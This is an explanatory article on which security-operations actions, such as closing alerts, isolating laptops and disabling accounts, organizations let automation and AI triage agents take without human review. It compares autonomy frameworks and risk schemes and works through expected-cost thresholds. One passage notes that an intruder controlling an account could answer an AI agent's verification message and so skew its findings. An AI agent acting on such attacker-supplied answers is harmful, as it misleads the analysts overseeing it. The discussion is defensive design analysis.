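# Which security actions organizations let automation take without review

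## Security response actions and what it means to leave them unreviewed

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Detection tools send the team alerts about possible attacks. Most alerts are false positives, set off by harmless activity. A real attack can quickly become serious because an intruder who controls one laptop or password will usually try to reach the rest of the network from there.

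Software now does much of this work. It can look up information about an alert, close the alert, quarantine a file, block traffic, disconnect a computer from the network or disable an account. It can wait for a person to approve any of these actions, or it can act first and have a person find out afterwards. Organizations treat the six actions differently, largely because a mistake in some does more harm than in others.

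The usual argument for automation is the volume of alerts. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, cite a study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The share of alerts that are false is much less clear. Citing various studies, the same paper puts it at up to 80% in one place, 90% in another and up to 99% in a third.

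### One alert, followed through

Suppose someone signs in to an employee's account late one evening from a country where the company has no staff. Twenty minutes later, a program nobody recognizes starts running on the employee's laptop.

Two different tools would probably raise the alarm. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which gathers logs from across the network and flags departures from normal activity, would flag the login. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on laptops and servers, would detect the program. EDR records activity, raises alerts and can act on the machine itself. Both alerts may then pass to a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs playbooks, or predefined sequences of steps carried out across many tools for a given kind of alert. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), government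 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, lists system quarantine, traffic blocking and credential revocation among the steps a playbook can take. It also states that a SOAR platform will never replace human responders.

The playbook first looks up whose laptop it is, whether the employee is travelling, and whether anyone has reported the foreign address as malicious. This step, called enrichment, changes nothing on any system.

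If the answers show that the employee is at a conference abroad and the program is a printer driver from the hotel, an analyst or the software can close the alert, which means marking it as needing no further work. Closing an alert doesn't disconnect any machine, but it requires a judgement that enrichment does not. If that judgement is wrong, the SOC misses an attack and no longer has an open alert about it.

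If the program looks hostile, a mild response is to quarantine the file, moving it to where it cannot run. In Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, an alert generally starts an automated investigation, which labels each piece of evidence malicious, suspicious or no threats found. Microsoft says the file can then be quarantined immediately or only after approval, depending on the customer's settings, and analysts can undo the quarantine later. If the same file turns up on other machines, the investigation expands to include them, but expanding it to ten or more devices requires a person's approval.

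The program may also have been exchanging data with a server on the internet. A playbook can instruct the firewall to block the server's address. A mistaken block cuts off everyone who needs anything hosted there, and one address often hosts many unrelated websites.

Isolating the laptop goes further by cutting it off from the network except for its link to the security tools, so analysts can still watch it while its user can do very little with it. Isolation doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password on another computer. In 2020 Microsoft wrote that analysts in its own SOC typically dealt with stolen passwords by disabling the account, resetting the password and expiring the user's authentication tokens, which keep a user signed in without entering the password again. The employee then cannot work from any device until somebody restores the account.

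Blocking, isolating and disabling are all forms of containment, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) as preventing an incident from expanding. NIST lists disabling a breached account under eradication, the later work of removing the attacker, but it counts as containment here because it also stops the intruder from using the account. NIST suggests that organizations consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network and halting an infected container. It also recommends that staff keep the ability to select and perform containment by hand.

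### What "unreviewed" means

An action is unreviewed if it takes effect before anyone has looked at that particular case. Writing the rule that triggers the action doesn't count as review, and neither does reading the log afterward.

A recent example comes from QNET, a direct-selling company that uses Defender. According to Microsoft, two detection engines flagged a malicious script on a QNET computer at 09:23:20. Defender cut the machine off the network 128 seconds later, at 09:25:28, without any action by the SOC. The software kept an audit log and could release the machine automatically. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, and there is no reason to think the isolation was a mistake. It still counts as unreviewed, because Defender acted without a person reviewing the decision first, whether or not the decision was right.

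Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, use a very similar test for software that keeps online services running. They define a system's authority by the strongest thing it does "without a new human decision", and they judge this by what each system did in its developers' evaluation, whatever autonomy the developers intended. Of 22 systems built on language models, 14 only gave advice, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could make changes. Their test is slightly stricter than asking whether anyone has looked at the case, because an analyst who happens to have the alert open when a playbook runs has looked at it without deciding anything.

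Between work done entirely by hand and work left entirely to software there are several ways of dividing the job. For the laptop, five of them look like this:

| Arrangement | What happens to the laptop | Does a person look first? | Nearest level in Mohsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does it | An analyst reads the alert and isolates the laptop | Yes | 0 |
| Software recommends | Software proposes isolation; the analyst decides and carries it out | Yes | 1 |
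| Software acts after approval | Software prepares the isolation and waits until an analyst approves this case | Yes, if the analyst reads it | 2 |
| Software acts under supervision | Software isolates the laptop; an analyst can stop or reverse the action | Usually not | 3 |
| Software acts, audit later | Software isolates the laptop; somebody checks a batch of such actions afterwards | No | 4 |

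Approval and supervision are easy to confuse because both let an analyst intervene, but they differ in what happens when the analyst is away. If isolating a laptop requires approval, the laptop stays connected until the analyst responds, whereas under supervision the automation takes it offline unless the analyst stops it.

One product can run several arrangements side by side. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes the options for Defender. Customers can let the software act on everything it classifies as malicious, or turn automated investigation off. They can also require approval for every file, only for files in core folders such as the Windows directory, or for all files outside temporary folders. If a customer requires approval only for core folders, Defender quarantines a malicious file in a user's downloads folder without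 review, but waits for approval before acting on one in the Windows directory. If nobody responds within seven days, the request expires and Defender treats it as rejected.

### Where the 2025 framework blurs the line

The levels in the table come from Mohsin and colleagues, who modelled their scale on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 0, analysts do everything. At Level 1, software scores alerts and suggests actions. At Level 2, it acts with human approval. At Level 3, it carries out defined tasks and calls on analysts in exceptional cases. At Level 4, it runs the whole response while people audit and set policy.

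Behind the levels stands a formula for autonomy, A, on a scale from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Human involvement is H = 1 − A. In an invented example, isolating a laptop has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.6, and both weights are 0.5. With no trust, A is 0.5 (Level 2). It rises to 0.75 (Level 3) when trust is 0.5, and to 0.95 (Level 4) when trust is 0.9.

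The formula is a poor way to decide what needs review because high trust can outweigh even the maximum risk. If risk rises to its maximum of 1 and trust stays at 0.9, A is still 0.93. At full trust, A is exactly 1, however dangerous the action. A can also fall outside its own scale, reaching −1 when both weights, complexity and risk are 1 and trust is 0. A continuous measure of human involvement also fits badly with approval, which a person either gave before the action or did not.

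The labels are also inconsistent. The heading for Level 3 is "Human-in-the-Loop", which usually means a person must approve each action. The text under it describes analysts who monitor the system and step in occasionally, and calls this "human-on-the-loop". A later passage groups Levels 2 and 3 together as human-on-the-loop, although Level 2 is supposed to wait for explicit approval. Elsewhere, Mohsin and colleagues describe Level 2 software as acting "autonomously" after an analyst confirms. In their main example of Level 2, the software starts isolating endpoints by itself and waits for confirmation only before it touches critical servers or privileged accounts. On that reading, Level 2 software can take an ordinary laptop offline without review.

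The wording matters because a manager who reports having "a human in the loop" could mean either arrangement, and only one of them has a person review the case before the laptop is taken offline.

### Three hard cases

A security action can be both unreviewed and pre-authorized. For example, the head of a SOC might approve a rule that isolates any laptop on which EDR finds a known credential-stealing tool. When the rule isolates a laptop a year later, that action is unreviewed because the approval covered a kind of case and nobody has looked at this one. It is still pre-authorized, unlike a response that software chooses without anyone's prior approval. Zhao and colleagues similarly separate systems that need explicit approval for an action from those that carry out reversible actions people approved in advance.

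The person who wrote an automated rule seems responsible for its results, but being responsible for a rule is different from reviewing the actions it triggers. A rule can become outdated after it is written, for example if the company hires penetration testers, who run credential-stealing tools as part of their job. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that without proper configuration and maintenance, a SOAR platform may mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate systems and disrupt services.

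By the definition, an action is also unreviewed if an analyst clicks "approve" without reading the case, even though the records show it as reviewed. The research system in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), for instance, cannot disconnect a machine until an analyst clicks an approval button, and it records the sign-off in a tamper-resistant log. The log can prove that someone clicked the button but not that anyone read the evidence, so approval counts put an upper limit on how much review took place.

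*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets a much stricter standard, requiring informed approval. The person must see the evidence, its origin and the uncertainty, and must form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. An ordinary pop-up that reads "Isolate this laptop?" fails because the question reveals the recommendation. These requirements are a sensible guard against rubber-stamping, but they describe good review. An action can count as reviewed with much less, such as when an analyst sees the recommendation, reads the evidence and agrees.

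In the third case, the reviewer works for an outside provider that the organization hires to monitor its systems, as many organizations do. Sophos, one such provider, offers two modes. In "Collaborate" mode, its analysts need the customer's written authorization before they act. In "Authorize" mode, they contain the threat themselves and tell the customer afterwards. Sophos says its analysts also act on Microsoft 365 accounts in this mode without the customer's active involvement.

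If a Sophos analyst examines the alert and then isolates the laptop, the action is reviewed even though no one at the customer knew about it, because the definition requires only that a person review it, whoever employs them. The action would be unreviewed if the provider's software acted alone, an option that NIST suggests considering for certain incidents, such as large floods of junk traffic. An outside analyst's review may be worth less, however, because in-house staff may understand the network better, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out. For example, an outside analyst may not know that this laptop runs the payroll every Thursday.

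Sophos also lets Collaborate customers tick a box that allows its analysts to act if they have tried every contact by phone and got no acknowledgment. In Defender's approval queue, an action does not go ahead if nobody responds. Customers using either arrangement could truthfully say that they require approval, even though the Sophos setting eventually allows action without a response.

### What makes a mistake expensive

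An action is high-consequence if it does a lot of harm when it is wrong. The criteria in NIST's guidance for choosing among containment measures include how critical the asset is, how much operations suffer, how recoverable the situation is, and how long the measure will stay in place. The harm from a mistaken automated action depends mostly on how many people or systems it affects, how important they are, how long the mistake takes to undo, and whether anyone notices.

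A security action can affect more computers than the one it targets. Hyper-V runs several virtual computers on one physical machine, and Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* notes that isolating a Hyper-V server cuts off all of them. Containing a router can take down the connections that run through it, so Defender shows a warning before an analyst can proceed.

The sources disagree about how easy it is to undo a device's isolation. *SENTINEL-RL* classes disconnecting a machine as irreversible and requires approval for it, but treats quarantining an inbox as reversible. Microsoft says that analysts can reconnect an isolated device at any time by pressing a button. Microsoft's description is more accurate for a typical laptop, but its documentation lists exceptions. Devices that reach the internet through a web proxy might not recover from full isolation. If a machine stops responding,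 an administrator must download a release script, which works only on certain versions of Windows, only for that device and only for three days. Even a successful release does not restore the working time lost during isolation, so reversibility is best described by how long the action takes to undo, which varies by machine.

Closing an alert disrupts less than any of the containment actions, but its errors can last the longest because people are less likely to notice them. A person whose Windows laptop is cut off from the network gets a notification and will soon call the help desk. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, so the mistake may go undetected until a ransom note appears weeks later.

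The same action can fall into either class depending on how important its target is. If a laptop is isolated by mistake, one employee loses some hours. Isolating a domain controller, the server that checks logins and enforces access rules across a Windows network, may leave people throughout the company unable to log in unless another one can take over. Accounts also differ in importance. In its 2020 description of its own SOC, Microsoft said its analysts isolated employees' computers and disabled user accounts, but worked with the owners or IT staff on servers and on service accounts, which programs use to run business systems. It gave the risk to the business as the reason for the caution over service accounts.

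Always waiting for a person to review actions on domain controllers is also risky, because an attack can spread during the delay. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% of cases it was the main machine spreading the ransomware, which can encrypt thousands of devices within minutes. These figures come from a vendor's post promoting a feature, but the mechanism is plausible because a domain controller holds everyone's credentials and much of the network has to be able to reach it.

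Fully isolating such servers could disrupt the business, so Microsoft Defender automatically blocks only the network functions that the attacker is using and leaves the essential ones running, according to Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025). Microsoft says that the full automatic isolation QNET received is available only for workstations. Trend Micro, a competitor, is more cautious and recommends excluding critical machines from certain response actions.

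## Three schemes for sorting actions by risk

Vendors settle part of the question through their defaults, as Microsoft does by reserving full automatic isolation for workstations. Organizations have to decide the rest themselves, and three published schemes offer ways to do so. One came from a US government-sponsored project in 2018 and the other two from the summer of 2026. All three sort actions rather than products, so the same software can take some actions without review and wait for approval on others.

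### Actions that do no harm even when the alert is wrong

The oldest scheme comes from Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense, a security automation framework sponsored by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA). *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018), a short paper from the project by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, begins by pointing out that many organizations had staff approve every response action but let their antivirus vendor take the same actions, even though they couldn't see how its software made decisions. The laboratory argued that since these organizations already accepted some automation, they should work out when to automate an action instead of debating whether to.

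Its answer is a grid that weighs the benefit of acting against the regret if the action breaks something:

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Removing malware; locking an account after repeated failed logins. Organizations already automate these. | Dealing with a hacked website that the business depends on; installing patches. These need oversight. |
| Low benefit | Blocking a suspect address that nobody in the organization has ever contacted; removing adware. This is the best place to add automation. | Disruptive responses to unconfirmed threats. Investigate first and don't automate. |

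"Benefit" here depends largely on whether anyone has confirmed the threat. Automation can still make sense when nobody has, if a mistake would do almost no harm, as when blocking an address that no one uses. Watson and Hancock (2018) write in *Low-Regret Response Actions* that a low-regret action stays low-regret even if the threat turns out not to be real.

The 2018 paper doesn't apply that idea consistently. It also uses "low-regret" for actions that experts recommend against a confirmed threat, which is a different property. Deleting a file is safe if the file is malware but may be harmful if it is part of the payroll system. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021), has a cleaner definition. It defines an automated action as low-regret if the action is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, whether or not the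 intelligence behind it is correct.

Frick applies the definition to indicators of compromise, which are addresses, domains and files that someone has linked to an attack. Organizations receive far more of these than analysts can check, so the software works through them in order:

1. It discards indicators that local rules identify as false positives, and any that existing tools already block.
2. It compares the rest with an allow list of resources the organization is known to use. An analyst reviews any match.
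3. It searches the organization's records for any past use of the address, site or file. If there is none, it blocks the indicator without review.
4. It checks the remainder against logs, reputation services and policy, blocks those that qualify and passes the others to an analyst.

The scheme relies mainly on the search for past use. Frick reports that in earlier pilots, up to 99% of the indicators that were not false positives passed it. The test is easy to run and doesn't require anyone to establish that the address is malicious. However, it covers only past activity. A company might sign up next week with a new supplier whose website the software blocked last month, so Frick recommends making every automated block easy for staff to undo.

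Four US states and Maricopa County, Arizona, tried the method on live government networks for a year. According to CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response*, blocking an indicator after first identifying it took an average of three days manually and about three minutes in the pilot. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that one state blocked a source early enough to stop 270,000 attacks on the day the source first appeared. That number probably counts connection attempts rather than serious break-ins. CISA paid for the pilot and the laboratory ran it, and neither published how many harmless addresses the participants blocked. Frick also states, without giving figures, that analysts got more done with their time when they checked the automation's results afterwards than when they reviewed each indicator first.

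The method suits blocking much better than other forms of containment. An organization can easily find an address that no one has used, but somebody is nearly always using the laptop or account that an alert concerns. If the alert is false, isolating the laptop or disabling the account will interrupt that person's work, so an organization that automates these actions must accept some regret and decide how much.

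### Writing the decision down

Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist known for the malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, is more concerned with who decided to allow an action than with whether it is safe. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes a table with one row for each security workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Without such a table, Zeltser argues, a team has to consult tool settings, instructions and people's memories to work out what its agents are allowed to do. The guide cites a 2026 survey by the training organization SANS, in which 41% of organizations said they used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy and 39% said they used it informally, with no policy.

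Each row records five decisions: how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. The first uses a five-level scale adapted, like Mohsin and colleagues' scale, from the one for self-driving cars. In Zeltser's summary for SANS, the levels are Manual, Advisory, Supervised, Conditional and Independent. They match the five arrangements in the earlier laptop example almost one for one, from an analyst doing everything to software acting alone with an audit afterwards. At Conditional, the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.

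The name "Supervised" is confusing, because software at that level of Zeltser's scale waits for approval. Software first acts without review at the Conditional level, and Zeltser calls the step up to that level the biggest jump in authority on the scale.

A workflow can have several levels at once, because Zeltser assigns them separately to reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The guide's main example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. A completed row for it might look like this, with the job title, the hourly limit and the expiry date invented:

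| Decision | Entry for phishing removal |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read mailboxes: Independent. Move a message to quarantine: Conditional, up to 50 an hour. Delete a message permanently: Supervised. |
| Accountable person | Head of email security |
| Gate | An analyst approves each permanent deletion. An administrator can restore anything in quarantine. |
| Residual risk | An employee misses a legitimate message until someone restores it. Quarantine prevents permanent loss. |
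| Reevaluation trigger | The agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter, or its model changes significantly. The row expires on February 28, 2027. |

The quarantine entry illustrates Zeltser's most useful advice. A team that doesn't trust an agent to delete messages can often change the action instead of adding a reviewer. If the agent moves messages to a place where an administrator can recover them, a mistake delays a message rather than losing it, and the agent can handle routine removals alone. Zeltser would still start the agent at Supervised and promote it when its record justified that.

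The expiry date is a good way to catch rules that have outlived the conditions they were written for. When a rule that isolates any laptop running a credential-stealing tool came up for renewal, somebody could point out that the organization has since hired penetration testers, who use such tools for work.

Other parts of the scheme are looser. A gate can mean that a person approves an action or that a person rolls it back, so a completed gate column doesn't show that anyone reviews the action in advance. The trigger of two wrongly removed messages is a count rather than a rate, so two mistakes in 50,000 removals would meet it just as two in 20 would. The count also depends on employees noticing that a message is missing.

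Zeltser's rule is to choose a level by weighing how far the damage from a mistake would spread against how fast someone could reverse it. The AI may act alone only when the reversal is fast enough. The rule is sensible, but the matrix doesn't define "fast enough", so two careful managers could fill in the same row differently.

### Limits for software that acts faster than people

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the July 2026 paper with the strict standard for informed approval, comes closer to a decision rule. It starts from the premise that some responses can't wait for human approval. If a computer is sending stolen data to an attacker, an approval that arrives in 20 minutes is of little use, and a team under that pressure will probably end up removing the approval step.

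The paper's solution is an "action envelope", a set of actions that an accountable person authorizes in advance, with bounds on each. The software takes actions inside the envelope immediately, but a supervisor can stop it, and people audit a sample afterwards. Any action outside the envelope waits for approval or is unavailable to the software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes reversibility the defining condition, so the organization must be able to undo any action in the envelope within a time it can tolerate.

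Five properties determine the highest level of autonomy an action may have. The first three are how much harm a mistake does, how easily someone can undo it, and whether the attack will move faster than a competent reviewer can respond. The fourth is whether an attacker can influence the information that triggers the action. The fifth, verifiability, is whether something other than the acting software can check that software's judgement.

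A second AI model counts as a check only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and the paper proposes measuring this. Testers compare how often the checker misses the first model's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 between the two rates indicates independence. If the checker misses 30% of the first model's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the two models share blind spots.

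The rule that combines the five properties is as follows:

| Highest level allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4: software acts; people learn of it later, if at all | Low harm, fast automatic undo, a good independent check, and little room for attackers to interfere | Enriching alerts |
| 3: software acts within an envelope | Too urgent for review, and either easy to undo or independently checkable; or all but one of the Level 4 conditions | Blocking an address, with automatic expiry |
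| 2: software acts after approval | High harm or hard to undo, with time for a proper review | Isolating a production system that has no automatic restoration |
| 1: software only advises | No good independent check, and either high harm or room for attackers to interfere | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

People always make some decisions, including whether to change an envelope, disable a security control or retrain a detection model. The paper allows Level 3 for isolating a production machine if there is tested, automatic restoration, and Level 2 otherwise. A button that reconnects the machine wouldn't meet this condition.

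Read literally, the rule allows an irreversible action at Level 3 if it is urgent and an independent check supports it, which contradicts the requirement that everything in the envelope be reversible. Some actions also fit two levels. Suppose an attacker forges traffic that seems to come from a supplier, and the software has no independent way to check the source. Blocking the supplier's address fits Level 3 because it is urgent and easy to undo, but it also fits Level 1 because the attacker controls the evidence. The table doesn't give either condition priority. Since it sets maximum levels, the cautious reading is that the lower level applies and that Level 3 always requires reversibility.

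The question about attackers also exposes a weakness in the 2018 grid. Locking an account after repeated failed logins counts there as high-benefit and low-regret, but anyone who knows an employee's username can trigger the lock by repeatedly entering a wrong password. An attacker could do this to a thousand employees and stop them from working.

### From criteria to working rules

Software needs more exact criteria than "low harm" or "easy to undo". One open template, *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, provides them for three actions. For each action, it lists the conditions that trigger it, the exclusions, the cases that need approval, and the steps for reversing it.

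Automatic isolation requires a high-confidence EDR alert and a file with more than ten malicious detections in Google's threat-intelligence service. The playbook must then confirm that the computer isn't on a "do not isolate" list, which would include domain controllers and core application servers. If the computer is tagged "production" or "high value", an analyst must approve the isolation. The software then tests the isolation by trying to connect to the computer, and alerts an analyst if the connection succeeds.

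Similarly, disabling an account requires several high-confidence alerts and unusual behaviour by the user. Listed service accounts are exempt unless special conditions apply. Disabling the account of an executive on a separate list requires management approval, and an analyst must approve any action against an account with administrative privileges. Any one of three conditions is enough to block an address, such as several internal computers contacting the same suspicious address. This looser rule makes sense because a mistaken block usually does less harm.

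These rules would be easy for an analyst to follow and audit, but they depend on complete lists. If nobody has put a new payment account on the list of critical service accounts, and it has no administrative privileges, the playbook will treat it like an ordinary employee's account. The file test can miss attacks, because malware written for a single target may have no malicious verdicts. The playbook would then leave the most carefully prepared attacks for a person to find. The template also requires all the conditions for isolation to hold but joins the last of them with "and/or", an ambiguity that a programmer would have to resolve.

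Another scheme sorts alerts by severity. In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for schools and universities. High-risk events can go straight to containment, medium-risk events wait for an administrator, and low-risk events go on a watchlist. Fixed rules set the severity, and a language model may explain the decision but can't change it. When blocking an address, the software checks its allow list twice, the second time just before acting, in case someone has added the address in the meantime. The blocks expire automatically.

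In laboratory tests, the rules routed all 30 borderline cases correctly, and a run of 100 events produced no unintended firewall rules. Because the tests began with simulated alerts, they show only that the software follows its rules, not whether the rules are good. Severity also measures the threat rather than the harm a response could do. Campus users often share an address, so blocking that address after a severe alert could disconnect a whole computer lab.

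Government guidance offers little help in deciding which actions to automate without review. The Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on SOAR in May 2025. CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation* describes it as a joint release, and the NSA (2025) also put its name to it. The agencies leave the choice of actions to each organization and focus on who should make it. They want security staff to identify what to automate, engineers to design it, developers to work out the effects on in-house software, and lawyers or compliance staff to consider the regulatory consequences.

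According to the Australian Signals Directorate, SOAR platforms are usually unsuitable for organizations that have no established SIEM or no experienced security team. Such organizations can't tell normal behaviour from abnormal, so they have no sound basis for letting software act on the difference. Those that go ahead should run regular exercises to test that the platform acts on alerts as intended.

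### The trade-off the schemes share

All three schemes compare the harm from acting on a false alert with the harm from waiting on a real one, though they use different terms. A short calculation makes the comparison explicit.

Suppose software raises an alert and is ready to contain the suspected attack. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, D the extra damage if containment waits for review, C the damage from a wrongful action, and r the cost of the review. Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly.

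If the software acts at once, the organization pays C whenever the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the software waits, the organization pays D whenever the alert is real and pays r every time, for an expected cost of pD + r. The disruption from containing a real attack is left out because it occurs either way. Acting at once is better when

(1 − p)C < pD + r

which is the same as

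p > (C − r) / (C + D)

When the review costs very little compared with the other amounts, the threshold is simply p = C/(C + D).

A useful test is the case of a SOC that sees suspicious activity on a service account supporting payment processing. Disabling the account may stop an intruder, but it may also stop customers from paying. The example comes from *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), a Cybersecurity Dive article sponsored and written by Tines, which sells automation software. Tines found that only 26% of the 70 practitioners it surveyed used AI for containment. The following table compares the payment account with an ordinary laptop, using invented dollar figures.

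| Case | C | D | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | $200 | $20,000 | about 1% |
| Payment service account | $300,000 | $100,000 | 75% |
| Same account, restorable within minutes | $30,000 | $100,000 | about 23% |
| Same account, no reviewer until morning | $300,000 | $900,000 | 25% |

On these figures, the software should isolate the laptop even on quite weak evidence. If there is a 5% chance that the alert is real, acting has an expected cost of $190 and waiting has an expected cost of $1,000. For the payment account, the software should wait even at a 60% chance of a real attack, because acting has an expected cost of $120,000, compared with $60,000 for waiting. At 90%, acting is cheaper, at $30,000 compared with $90,000.

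The last two rows show why the same action can deserve different treatment in different organizations, or in one organization at different hours. A tested way of restoring the account reduces the harm from a mistake, which lowers the threshold from 75% to 23%. Zeltser's quarantine and the automatic restoration in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* rely on the same reasoning. Having nobody on duty at night also lowers the threshold, but for a much worse reason, since the longer wait for review does more harm.

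Frick's low-regret actions are the extreme case because a mistake costs less than a review. If wrongly blocking an unused address costs $5 and a review costs $25, the confidence threshold for acting without review falls below zero, so the software should act however doubtful the alert is. Frick can therefore ignore whether the intelligence is correct.

### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers make mistakes, and allowing for them usually favours acting sooner. An older expected-value method for failure detection, *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, accordingly requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine. The same can be done here. Let m be the chance that a reviewer dismisses a real attack, M the total damage when that happens, and f the chance that the reviewer approves action on a false alert. Acting at once is then better when

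(1 − p)(1 − f)C < p[(1 − m)D + mM] + r

Suppose the reviewer errs 10% of the time in each direction and a dismissed attack on the payment system costs $1 million, also an invented figure. The threshold then drops from 75% to about 59%. It would drop further if a tired reviewer approved nearly everything, because review would still delay the response but provide little protection. For this reason, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* favours auditing a sample of well-bounded actions over approving each one when the volume is high.

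A harder problem is that organizations rarely know p. Mohsin and colleagues cite false-alert rates from 80% to 99%, which would put the average chance of a real attack between 20% and 1%. With a threshold of about 1%, isolating the laptop is clearly justified at 20% but roughly break-even at 1%. Both averages are far below the 75% threshold for the payment account, so the software would need strong evidence about the particular case. Estimating p also requires knowing what normal activity looks like. The Australian Signals Directorate says this takes at least several weeks to establish, and warns that if intruders are already inside, the organization may record their activity as normal. Attackers can also raise or lower p by deliberately setting off alerts or avoiding them.

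The costs may be just as uncertain. Tines points out in Cybersecurity Dive that a risk score can't show whether disabling the payment account will pause a background task or stop every purchase. Only the people who run the service know that, and many SOCs have never asked them. Even a good estimate of C and D shows only which choice is cheaper. Somebody still needs the authority to interrupt payments, and Tines argues that the software shouldn't get that authority merely because an approver didn't answer.

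The formula's most dangerous simplification is that it treats each alert separately. A 1% threshold for laptops means wrongly isolating up to 99 of them for every real attack. This nearly breaks even, since 99 mistakes at $200 each cost $19,800 and one delay costs $20,000, but few companies would tolerate it. That may be partly why the runbook requires more than ten malicious verdicts, a far higher bar than the formula suggests.

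Mistakes also tend to happen in batches. A faulty detection rule that flags a common office program as malware can isolate 3,000 laptops in a few minutes. At $200 each, that comes to $600,000, but the real cost is almost certainly higher, because the help desk can't restore 3,000 machines as quickly as one and people can't borrow a colleague's computer when nobody has a working one. A human reviewer would probably become suspicious after a few identical alerts, but the formula leaves out this benefit of review because it treats each alert separately.

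Limits on the number of actions can replace some of that protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes rate limits in its envelope for blocking addresses, while *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* sets no maximum for any of its three actions. A limit of five automatic isolations an hour would stop the faulty rule after five laptops. But in a real ransomware attack, it would leave the sixth infected machine connected until somebody answered the alert.

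## Looking up information and closing false alerts

Enrichment and closing often run as one automated job, although a wrong closure can do far more harm than a failed lookup.

### How software investigates an alert

A traditional playbook runs the same series of lookups on every alert of a given type. For the foreign login in the earlier example, it would copy the username and internet address from the alert, look them up and attach the results for an analyst. Hubbard (2026) writes in *The Augmented Analyst* that one unexpected input can break the whole workflow.

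An AI agent chooses its later lookups according to what the earlier ones returned. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how this works in Google Security Operations:

1. By default, the agent starts five minutes after the alert, which gives related events time to arrive.
2. It checks the alert's details for signs of clearly harmless activity. If it rates the alert low-risk, the investigation ends there.
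3. Otherwise, it looks up addresses, domains and files in Google's threat intelligence, finds out when the organization first and last saw them, searches for related network traffic, and works out which program started which.
4. It looks for gaps in the evidence and runs more searches to fill them.
5. It labels the alert a true or false positive, gives a confidence level and writes an explanation.

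An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. The agent saves time by ending investigations of low-risk alerts early, but as a result it looks least closely at the alerts it is most likely to dismiss.

Some agents also gather information from employees. Dropzone AI's *SANS AI Product Briefing Dropzone* describes an agent that checks work calendars for travel plans and messages employees on Slack or Microsoft Teams to ask about a suspicious login. A trip in the calendar could explain a login from abroad within seconds. But an intruder who controls the account may be able to read and answer the agent's message, and so influence what enrichment finds.

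### Who closes the alert

According to Microsoft, its Security Alert Triage Agent assigns itself each new alert and investigates it. The agent resolves alerts it classifies as false positives without waiting for an analyst to review them. If it finds a real threat, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Analysts can read the agent's reasoning afterwards and change the verdict.

Customers choose which types of alert the agent handles. The version for emails that employees report as suspicious is generally available, while the versions for cloud and identity alerts are in preview. For cloud and identity alerts, the agent needs permission to manage alerts and read-only access to other security data. For reported emails, it also needs permission to read their content.

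Before the agent existed, Microsoft already had a built-in rule that automatically resolves alerts about reported emails. Microsoft tells customers to turn this rule off because the agent skips alerts that are already resolved. For customers that used the rule, the agent replaces one kind of automatic closure with a more careful one.

Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails in most organizations are false positives. It also says that one customer, St. Luke's University Health Network, saves nearly 200 hours a month by having the agent handle thousands of them. Neither figure measures how many real phishing emails the agent closed.

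Google lets each customer's playbook determine whether an alert is closed without review. In an example from Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, the playbook closes an alert if the agent labels it a false positive with high confidence, and sends it to an analyst if the agent's confidence is low or medium. A playbook can also pause and ask a person whether to close or escalate the alert, as in an example from Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases*. The same agent could therefore close alerts without review for one customer but not for another. TechInformed reports that the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many were closed without review.

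CrowdStrike's equivalent labels each alert a true or false positive and recommends what to do next, and customers decide when automated actions follow. CrowdStrike (2025) says these labels matched its own analysts' more than 98% of the time, but the match rate is a poor measure of missed attacks. If 99% of alerts are false, software that closes every alert will match a perfect analyst's labels 99% of the time and miss every attack.

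### How many organizations do this

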